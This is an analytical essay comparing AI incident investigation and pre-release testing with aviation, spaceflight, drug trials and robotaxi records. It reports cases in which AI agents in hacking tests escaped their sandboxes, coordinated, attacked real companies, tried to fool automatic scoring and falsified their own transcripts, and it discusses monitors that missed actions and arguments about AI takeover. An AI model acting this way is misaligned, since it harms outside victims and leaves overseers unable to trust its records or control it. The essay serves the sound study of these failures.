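This was a real repair, and much faster than the one to the fan blades. OpenAI also found that when the model improved on evaluations based on real incidents, it behaved more safely in use, a link that iterative deployment depends on. However, OpenAI investigated itself, gave no figures for how many actions the monitor caught, and decided which missed actions were minor.

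OpenAI did not apply the lesson across the whole company either. It published this account on July 20 and said that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access. Nine days earlier, agents in one of its hacking tests had begun their attack on Hugging Face. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, OpenAI later ran an automatic review system on records of that attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. As with ultrasound in 2017, a way to catch the fault existed before the next failure, but nobody had required it everywhere.

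### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in that test isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs of trouble, the kind that near-miss reporting is meant to make use of.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests, and it found that Claude models had attacked three outside companies (BTPM, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, 2026). Anthropic had misunderstood its arrangement with the firm that set up the sandboxes, and the models had internet access they should not have had. The models mistook real organisations for the test's fictional targets. Anthropic saw no sign that its models were trying to cheat, whereas OpenAI's agents were.

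The earliest of the three attacks took place in April, and neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed any of them. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic found the attacks by auditing 141,006 test runs. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told the reporters that Anthropic had found the hacks "because they started looking for them" and that nobody knew how common such attacks were.

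Anthropic's audit used an AI to search the records and missed a fourth incident, from January. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The article also reports that OpenAI's agents had also left messages for one another on ten other websites. Six independent investigators provided that information.

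The episode is good evidence that sharing reports of failures is useful. One company's disclosure led a competitor to find four incidents of its own, some of them months old. United's warning in 1974 might have helped TWA in a similar way if it had been shared.

### Investigation by invitation

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all, whereas the NTSB usually takes one to two years to complete an investigation. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access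 to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where its report notes otherwise.

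Even on these terms, outsiders at METR reached a different explanation of the attack from the one OpenAI first gave. OpenAI had said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to know how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The difference mattered for the repair, because a company that believed the first explanation might have secured the answers without addressing the agents' motive to fool the scoring.

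METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so it had to give much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also tampered with the evidence, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. AI companies can record far more than an airline can, including much of a model's written reasoning, but an AI agent, unlike an aircraft, can sometimes alter its own records.

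METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It says this influenced some drafting and editing decisions but not its main conclusions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this, because Boeing cannot refuse to let it investigate.

Some officials can demand answers from AI companies. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more information about the attack, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. But their job is to establish whether a company broke the law, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to limit what it says. The NTSB, by contrast, investigates what caused an accident and leaves it to the courts to decide who is to blame.

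By 2017 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was calling for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. In 2022 the US government set up a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, to study major computer break-ins. It could not compel companies to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI investigator would therefore need the legal power to compel evidence and some protection from changes of government, as well as money.

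*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) discusses how an investigator would examine incidents involving AI agents. It draws on an aviation method that separates a person's unsafe act from the conditions that contributed to it, such as the surroundings. It also recommends that developers keep logs of their agents' actions so that investigators can request them.

### Duties to report

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission can now fine those that don't. A draft of the law's accompanying code of practice asked companies for the chain of events behind each incident and an analysis of its root cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* pointed out at the time that the EU had not described how to do this analysis. A company could therefore comply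 by submitting a much shallower account than the NTSB would accept.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow, and losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

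The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so at least some of them might fall outside California's definition. A law of this kind works more like an accident report than like NASA's scheme, because it covers disasters and near-disasters but leaves out many earlier, less serious incidents that people could learn from. In September 2026, OpenAI told ITPro that AI companies still had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that OpenAI was drafting one. A standard written by a company could help, but NASA's scheme works partly because the people who receive the reports have no commercial interests and cannot punish anyone.

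### The charge that AI companies lack rigour

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a harsher comparison with aviation in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*. It is an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. The supplement quotes the NTSB's report on the 2018 fan-blade accident, including its cycle counts and its analysis of the metal. Such reports contain nearly 200 pages of data and examinations. Yudkowsky and Soares say that serious safety organisations investigate every failure in detail and take oddities seriously, because disasters often begin as several small malfunctions. AI companies, by contrast, they say, offer journalists and investors reassuring platitudes and are not "even mildly cautious or rigorous".

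OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence against the claim that AI companies show no rigour at all. It paused a valuable model over failures that had not yet caused serious harm, and published an account of them. After the Hugging Face attack, it gave outside researchers unredacted transcripts and let them publish conclusions that differed from its own. METR called this an excellent precedent.

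A narrower version of the charge still holds. Anthropic overlooked real attacks for months, and OpenAI's best safeguards were not protecting its most dangerous tests. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and his colleagues that many security specialists would consider Anthropic's lapse "sloppy", and that an ordinary security company might face lawsuits over it. AI companies can copy the methods that aviation had to invent, which weakens the defence that aviation was also careless when it was young.

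Yudkowsky and Soares do not think greater rigour would be enough. They argue that people "grow" AI models instead of building them, and so do not understand what goes on inside them. They also argue that some failures would leave nobody alive to investigate. The lack of understanding is a problem even for failures that everyone survives.

### Finding a cause, and keeping it fixed

The NTSB's explanation of why the fan blades broke also showed which other blades were at risk. Stress on the dovetail caused cracks that grew with use, so the FAA could set a number of flights after which mechanics had to check for them.

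Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found causes too. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, the sandboxes were leaky, and a shared piece of software let the agents communicate. Engineers can repair all of these problems. OpenAI also reported that its models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran them with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, according to CyberScoop. The experiment was useful because it showed how strongly a model's surroundings affect its behaviour.

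None of this explains why a model with an impossible task would attack another company instead of reporting that it was stuck. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. No one has found an equivalent of the crack, something inside the model that an inspector could measure before it caused trouble. OpenAI came closest when it found that its models forgot instructions in long sessions and improved their behaviour by training them to remember. But this finding described only what the models did, and whatever inside them caused the forgetting could still cause other failures.

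A repair must also reach the other systems with the same fault. The FAA ordered its inspections because it judged the danger likely to exist "in other products of the same type design". Copies of a single AI model are more alike than any two engines, so a developer can correct all of them almost at once, without waiting until 2028 for spare parts. But training the next model may bring back the old fault or create a new one, as happened when OpenAI's long-running model proved much more persistent than the models its safeguards had been designed for.

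Repairs outside the model should last longer. A better sandbox or monitor can protect the next model too, unless that model is capable enough to get around it. Old evaluations remain useful, but someone has to rerun them and write new ones for whatever the new model does differently. Airlines can use what investigators learn about an engine for decades, whereas AI developers have to pay to repeat part of this work for every generation.

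## The objection that some failures allow no second attempt

Investigators traced the fan-blade failures because they were alive to examine the engines, and the FAA could then order airlines to inspect the rest. Critics of the engineering view think an AI failure might leave nobody able to do either. Their argument has four premises:

1. People can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still correct whatever failed.
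2. A misaligned AI, if capable enough, could kill people or take control from them for good, so that nobody could undo its failure.
3. Companies are trying to build AI that capable and will probably succeed.
4. Nobody can safely rehearse the moment when an AI first has this power, because a test is safe only when the AI lacks it.

The first AI to gain such power must therefore already be aligned when it does. Critics use the term "first critical try" for the first time an AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe if it were misaligned.

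Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the argument most forcefully. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity gets only "one real shot". MIRI's *The Problem* defends the claim about capability by arguing that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that systems as general as people would probably lead quickly to systems that surpass them in economic, scientific and military ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this part of the argument because they expect people to keep limiting what AI has the power to do.

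The four premises together imply that people cannot repeat the first critical try, but not that they would fail it. To conclude that they would fail, critics need the further claim that developers will not learn enough from weaker AI in safe conditions. Most of the disagreement is about this claim.

### From the test track to the solar corona

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the conditions in which engineers test a system and those in which people use it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, gives an example in the discussion of *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Suppose engineers have tested a car only on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car might work 99.99% of the time on that track but only 10% of the time, or never, at high speed in cold rain.

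Carmakers can find out how a tyre grips in the wet by testing it on a wet road. AI developers have no equivalent test, because the condition that worries critics is a real opportunity to seize power. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Yudkowsky compares the difficulty to choosing a trustee. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a patient thief would return a sum too small to be worth stealing. A thief also behaves better when watched, and a capable AI might too, which is not a concern when testing tyres.

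Engineers sometimes succeed on a first attempt in conditions they could not reproduce. Byrnes's colleagues worked on a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's corona. The component had to work the first time, and it did. They could not test it in the corona, so they tested parts of the problem on Earth, such as heat and radiation. In projects of this kind, engineers predict what each instrument will read and compare the prediction with the measurement, because a mismatch can expose something their models left out, even when the component passes the test.

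This example is encouraging, but the success depended on knowing how the device worked. Byrnes thinks engineers can handle a distribution shift only if they understand a system well enough to predict how it will behave in the new conditions. He doesn't think anyone understands AI that well. In his view, the methods used on the solar probe are the minimum needed to make the task "very difficult" instead of "hopeless".

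Yudkowsky's examples suggest that understanding might not be enough either. NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and could test a spacecraft in a vacuum chamber, but it could not keep one weightless on the ground for 11 months.

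Repair from a distance has limits too. The Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the program that aimed the antenna, so no later correction could reach the lander. Losing the ability to make repairs is a greater concern with AI because a misaligned system could have a motive to disable it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had already falsified records that investigators needed.

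But NASA lost only a spacecraft, so its engineers could study the Mars Observer's failure and build better probes. The people who worked on the Parker component inherited lessons from many earlier missions. Yudkowsky accepts that the Mars Observer was a single attempt only for the people who had staked their work on it. Spaceflight therefore shows that a profession can become good at first attempts, partly by failing at some of them. AI developers would have to learn the same skill from failures small enough to survive.

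### Ever larger bombs

OpenAI is reassured by its expectation that AI will improve continuously. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one writer's opinion and not the institute's, objects that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows an existing trend, and a predictable trend can still lead to danger.

Byrnes goes further and considers it irrelevant how gradually AI advances. He expects that there will eventually be millions of very fast AIs that can coordinate, invent new technologies and reorganise the world if they choose. In his view, this situation will differ greatly from a closed test environment, however small the steps that lead there. He compares gradual testing to checking whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one a tenth of the planned size, then one two tenths of that size, and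 so on. Each test that did not ignite the atmosphere would show that a bomb of that size was safe, but the first bomb above the limit, if there is one, would kill everybody.

The comparison is a good argument against tests that have only two results. A physicist could learn more from the small bombs by measuring how hot the surrounding air became and calculating how hot a larger explosion would make it. But that calculation requires a theory, and a physicist with a good enough theory might not need the series of bombs.

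This is roughly what happened in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. As Yudkowsky and Soares recount, some of its scientists feared that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing heat that would spread the reaction around the world. Such a reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. The physicists could put limits on both rates from what they already knew, and they found that the air would lose energy faster, so any reaction that started would die out. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided before the calculation that he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million.

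The nuclear case also fits a distinction in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true value is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same class. That seems right, but a speculative risk can still need an answer before the trial, as the Manhattan Project's scientists recognised.

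With the asteroid and the bomb, people knew from physics what to measure or calculate. Nobody has comparable laws for what a more capable AI will try to do, which limits how confident both critics and optimists can be. The MIRI response offers the theoretical principle that more intelligent minds have a strategic advantage over less intelligent ones. As evidence, it cites the last 50,000 years, in which many large animals died out around the time people reached their regions. It adds that scientists have no duty to test the principle by building something likely to kill them. This argument is a good reason for caution, but it is much weaker than the Los Alamos calculation, because it gives no probability and does not predict how an AI would use its advantage.

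Yudkowsky says he never proposed working out safety on paper, though critics like him are sometimes thought to want this. He says that no mathematical guarantee still holds once conditions differ from those in which people tested the system. Byrnes wants many tests and a theory to compare them with. If they are right, researchers should spend part of their effort on explaining why models behave as they do, because more tests of the current kind would not supply the missing theory.

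### Warnings, trust and partial failures

Unlike a bomb just too small to ignite the atmosphere, which would look like any other bomb, AI models have given warning of danger. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI withdrew a model called GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of alignment failures, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his AI newsletter (*AI #188*). The company's long-running model and that year's break-ins also gave warning, and people survived them. Defenders of the engineering view can reasonably expect more such warnings.

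Relying on such warnings, though, means assuming that the fault behind a catastrophe would also appear in weaker models. An AI that reasons well will not attempt a takeover it expects to lose, so the absence of attempts by weak models is little evidence about strong ones. It also means assuming that developers remove the cause when they train away the behaviour they saw. The incidents of 2026 cannot confirm either assumption, because nobody can count the faults that stayed hidden.

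A comment on Yudkowsky's essay gives a more careful version of this reply. If a kind of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it while it is harmless. If it appears only late, researchers can use the earlier, weaker models, which do not have it, to do a great deal of safety work.

The MIRI response disputes the second half of this reasoning. OpenAI says it hopes to use more intelligent AI to align superintelligence, but admits that nobody has proved this will work. An AI able to solve alignment might be about as capable as one able to cause a catastrophe, and MIRI's writer says nobody knows where the two thresholds lie or how far apart they are. The writer also thinks a company that warns of human extinction has to show that its product will not cause it.

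The point about thresholds is a strong objection to relying on one AI to solve the whole problem, but less so to having many weaker models do smaller pieces of research that people can check. However, much alignment research requires judgement, and METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations showed that models are still weak at that.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the critics by proposing that AI systems be promoted gradually from minor jobs to important ones. Banks and employers treat people this way, even though a thief might handle ten dollars honestly. But they do not rely on past conduct alone. Auditors still check a fund manager with a billion dollars, and a court can imprison one who steals it. The arrangement works because the people who grant the power remain stronger than the person who receives it. To use it for AI, one must assume either that the system cannot tell a minor job from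 a chance to take over, or that people could still stop it after its promotion. People could probably stop any of today's agents, but it is much less clear that they could stop an AI more capable than themselves, which is the case the critics started from.

Some optimists also expect a total failure to come only after many partial ones. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, one commenter imagines a data centre full of superintelligent AIs of which 99.9% are aligned. Engineers have some experience building reliable systems from unreliable parts, so the aligned majority might contain the rest. This requires the AIs to fail independently, and copies of one model might not.

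Yudkowsky also objects more generally that a project can consist of many repeatable steps and still allow only one attempt. A company can redesign a shoe as often as it likes, but its founders usually get one chance before the money runs out. His main example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built from 1929 to stop another German invasion. French commanders had learned from the First World War, but they left a gap at the Ardennes forest. They expected an army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

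The example is less one-sided than Yudkowsky makes it. He mentions in passing that French war games had suggested the Germans might come through the Ardennes, and that the generals ignored the warning. France was therefore warned, without suffering serious harm, of the exact failure that later defeated it. Partial failures can reveal a fatal weakness, but somebody has to be willing to act on them in time.

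### How much preparation can change the odds

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, restated the dispute in terms of probability when he replied to Yudkowsky's essay. At each level of capability, Marks argues, there is some chance of a catastrophe from which people could not recover. The process continues until a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that will deal properly with whatever follows. If there are *n* levels, and *p*₁ is the chance of catastrophe at the first, *p*₂ at the next and so on, the chance of getting through them all is

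(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

If there were ten levels with a 2% risk at each, the total risk would be about 18%. If work on weaker models halved the risk at every level, the total would fall to just under 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why both sides can accept that there are critical tries and still disagree about the danger.

Marks thinks that preparation can make a substantial difference, through research on weaker models, stronger defences in the rest of society and useful work done by the models themselves. How much it helps will depend on how long people have with the weaker models, how well they use that time and how closely those models resemble the stronger ones. He complains that Yudkowsky describes many ways such work could fail but seldom answers the best reasons for expecting it to succeed.

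The complaint is fair, because lost spacecraft and fallen forts show that a distribution shift can be fatal but not how large the shift will be for AI. Yudkowsky answers that it must be larger than the one between a NASA test chamber and space, because developers understand the inside of an AI much less well than NASA understood space. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of what developers learn will still apply after the shift, and Marks has no measurement of that either.

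Which occasion counts as critical also matters. Another commenter names three candidates: the first moment when existing AIs could take over if they all conspired, the decision to let AIs run safety research, and the superintelligence those AIs would later build. The earliest could involve models quite similar to ones that developers had already studied. Developers would then have a smaller gap to cross than the one between today's chatbots and a superintelligence, but they would have to cross it sooner.

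### Speed as a separate problem

Fast progress would weaken the comparison with aviation even if people could survive every AI failure. The findings about the fan blades stayed useful because the engine hardly changed. When a product changes completely before investigators finish studying it, much of what they learn no longer applies. Fast progress and the lack of a second attempt also need different remedies, because more time between models would allow more repairs but would not make the critical attempt repeatable.

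OpenAI had replaced the withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November 2026, within about two months. Anthropic and Google released new models at about the same time, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Even people who only describe the field have trouble keeping up with it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) had to update their international safety report within a year of its first edition, as they explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best models could complete in half of their attempts grew from about 40 minutes of human work to over two hours.

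Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow AI development in dangerous kinds of work. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because companies could not greatly increase the amount of driving at each stage without endangering people. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It argues that cars took so long because AI learned little from each hour of driving, and that future AI may not have this limitation. In any case, a company that uses AI to improve its own models is in a position more like AlphaZero's, since it does not have to test each stage on public roads.

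Forecasts for this kind of self-improvement vary widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which gives the AI Futures Project's view, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

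Their main evidence is METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and from this they calculate that AI alone is multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said that he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more computers or new data. He described a loop in which better AI makes better use of the same machines, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that this kind of rapid acceleration will produce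 AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

The AI Futures Project's forecast leaves developers less than 14 months, from its publication to the end of 2027, to find and repair faults before the superhuman researcher arrives. At OpenAI's recent pace, that is time for about seven new models. By comparison, about 20 months passed between the first fan-blade failure and the one that led the FAA to require inspections. If the loop that Erdil describes began, a year's worth of progress would take about 18 days, so more than two years' worth would occur during a six-week repair.

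Erdil's median date of 2040 leaves about 14 years, slightly more than the 12 that will have passed between the first Southwest failure and the deadline for strengthening the engine covers. That would be enough time for something like aviation's process of investigating failures, agreeing on remedies and checking whether they worked. But a median means an even chance of an earlier date, and Erdil puts the chance of an early explosion at about one in five.

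There are good reasons to doubt the shorter forecast. Isshiki, writing for the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that in December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model gave dates of May 2031 for AI that could write software almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence. A forecast that moves by several years within one year could easily move again. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were between 1.3 and 3, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's account. Mowshowitz, whose position is between the two camps, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and argues that a good plan has to work whether or not it arrives.

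A person can dispute Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try and still worry about how fast AI is advancing. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, had earlier accused Yudkowsky of sliding from the claim that the first critical try must succeed to the claim that people can learn nothing useful beforehand. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by then Christiano saw a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants developers to stop advancing the most capable systems until alignment and security are ready. This is consistent with his earlier criticism, because experiments on weaker models can help only if researchers have time to do them.

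Christiano's view of the next year is an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, as Mother Jones points out. But companies have begun to treat the pace of AI development as something they could control. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a second essay on pacing the most advanced AI, with proposals for legislation, and that OpenAI has suggested a way to measure progress in its underlying models that could help with pacing.

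## Testing before release, from drug trials to AI evaluations

If some AI failures would leave nobody able to learn from them, developers have to find the dangerous faults before release. Drug companies already do this. Most medicines that enter human trials never reach the market, and those that do have passed a series of tests judged by someone other than the manufacturer.

### How drug trials work

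In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory and animal results before it gives a new drug to anyone. Human trials then have three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take gradually larger doses so doctors can learn how much the body tolerates. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to a few hundred patients with the target disease and look for common side effects and early signs that it works. Phase 3 is a comparison involving several hundred to several thousand patients, meant to settle whether the drug works.

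A trial of a back pain drug needs a control group because many patients feel better after a month whatever they take. Researchers randomly assign some patients to the new drug and others to a placebo or the existing treatment, so that the groups are otherwise alike. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who received the drug, because people who expect to improve tend to report that they have.

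The company pays for the trials and runs them, but it must state in advance which result will count as success. This stops it from searching the data afterwards for something that happened to improve. The FDA's own doctors and statisticians then examine the data and decide whether the company may sell the drug.

American law has not always demanded this much. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries also prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up its approval in the United States because the safety evidence was inadequate. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs are effective as well as safe. Regulators need evidence of both because they can't judge whether a side effect is worth accepting until they know what benefit the drug brings.

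Testing continues after approval because trials miss rare harms. Companies choose the size of a trial to detect the benefit, as the biostatistics blog post *rule of three* (2008) explains, and a trial of that size is usually too small to reveal a rare side effect. In 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. About 10,000 infants had received it in trials, and five had developed a dangerous bowel blockage, too few to rule out chance. Reports from doctors after the launch revealed the danger, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine within about a year. Later studies put the extra risk at roughly one in 10,000. The makers of the next two vaccines against the virus ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each.

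### An FDA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body later that year. Under a scheme like the one for drugs, a developer might test a model in a closed laboratory, then with a few trusted users, and then in a larger comparison with what people already use. A regulator would decide at each step whether the model could go further. OpenAI followed a similar order when it restored access to its long-running model, but it set the passing standard itself.

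Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying the FDA would suit AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define. A pill contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, but an AI model behaves differently depending on the instructions and tools around it, as OpenAI found when it ran its models with those used in ChatGPT. A regulator could approve a model together with its safeguards, but many companies build their own products on the same model, and each product might need its own trial.

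Carpenter and Ezell also point out how uncertain people are about which harms to look for. A drug trial tests a claim about a particular disease, while a general model has no single use. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam. They think the score shows very little about whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards recalling and applying memorised information. They recommend testing AI with professionals in realistic work. This is probably the closest equivalent to a phase 3 trial, but a developer would need one for every profession that might use the model.

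Narayanan and Kapoor would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it, and cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices as an example. They also warn that limiting who may have powerful models would concentrate the market in a few companies.

Regulating how a product is used suits something like the sepsis tool, which could harm patients only once a hospital used it, but it doesn't help with dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, so approval at the point of sale would have come too late. Drug law handles this problem by involving the regulator before the first human dose. A similar AI law would have to cover models that companies use only internally, and developers would probably resist it much more than a licence for finished products.

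### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

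Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure.

The formula gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should also use whatever else they know about the system, which can greatly reduce the testing needed. For example, engineers who know how a metal part wears out don't have to run it three million times. AI developers have much less such knowledge, so they depend more on the number of trials.

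The trials must also resemble use, because a distribution shift can make a clean record irrelevant. They must differ enough from each other, since running one scenario three million times tests only that scenario. Even if all 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's audit had been clean, the rule would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in 47,000. Somebody also has to notice the failures, and that audit missed one. If a monitor catches only a fraction *d* of failures, the upper limit rises to 3/(*n* × *d*), so a monitor that misses half doubles the number of trials needed for the same limit.

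### Waymo's record

Americans have about one road death for every 100 million miles they drive. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), RAND, a policy research organisation, calculated that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to do this, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. RAND concluded that the true test would be widespread use, which very strict safety standards might never allow.

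Less serious harms take far fewer miles to measure. RAND's full report puts the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the same rule, about 3.9 million injury-free miles could show that a car matches that rate.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about 3 instead of 58). Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over that distance, and even with no deaths, Waymo's total would fall just short of RAND's 275 million miles.

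An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the main finding. It excluded minor scrapes that a human driver would not have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Results ranged from a 76% reduction in Phoenix to a 4% increase in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

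The comparison may somewhat overstate the cars' safety advantage. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, but Waymo's cars would replace those drivers too.

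Neither analysis included freeways, where Waymo has since suspended rides twice. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On November 5 three cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day.

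Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes 11 times from the beginning of October. Waymo changed where its cars could drive so that they would meet fewer closures, but three of the 11 entries happened on a single day three days later. Waymo then recalled about 4,500 vehicles.

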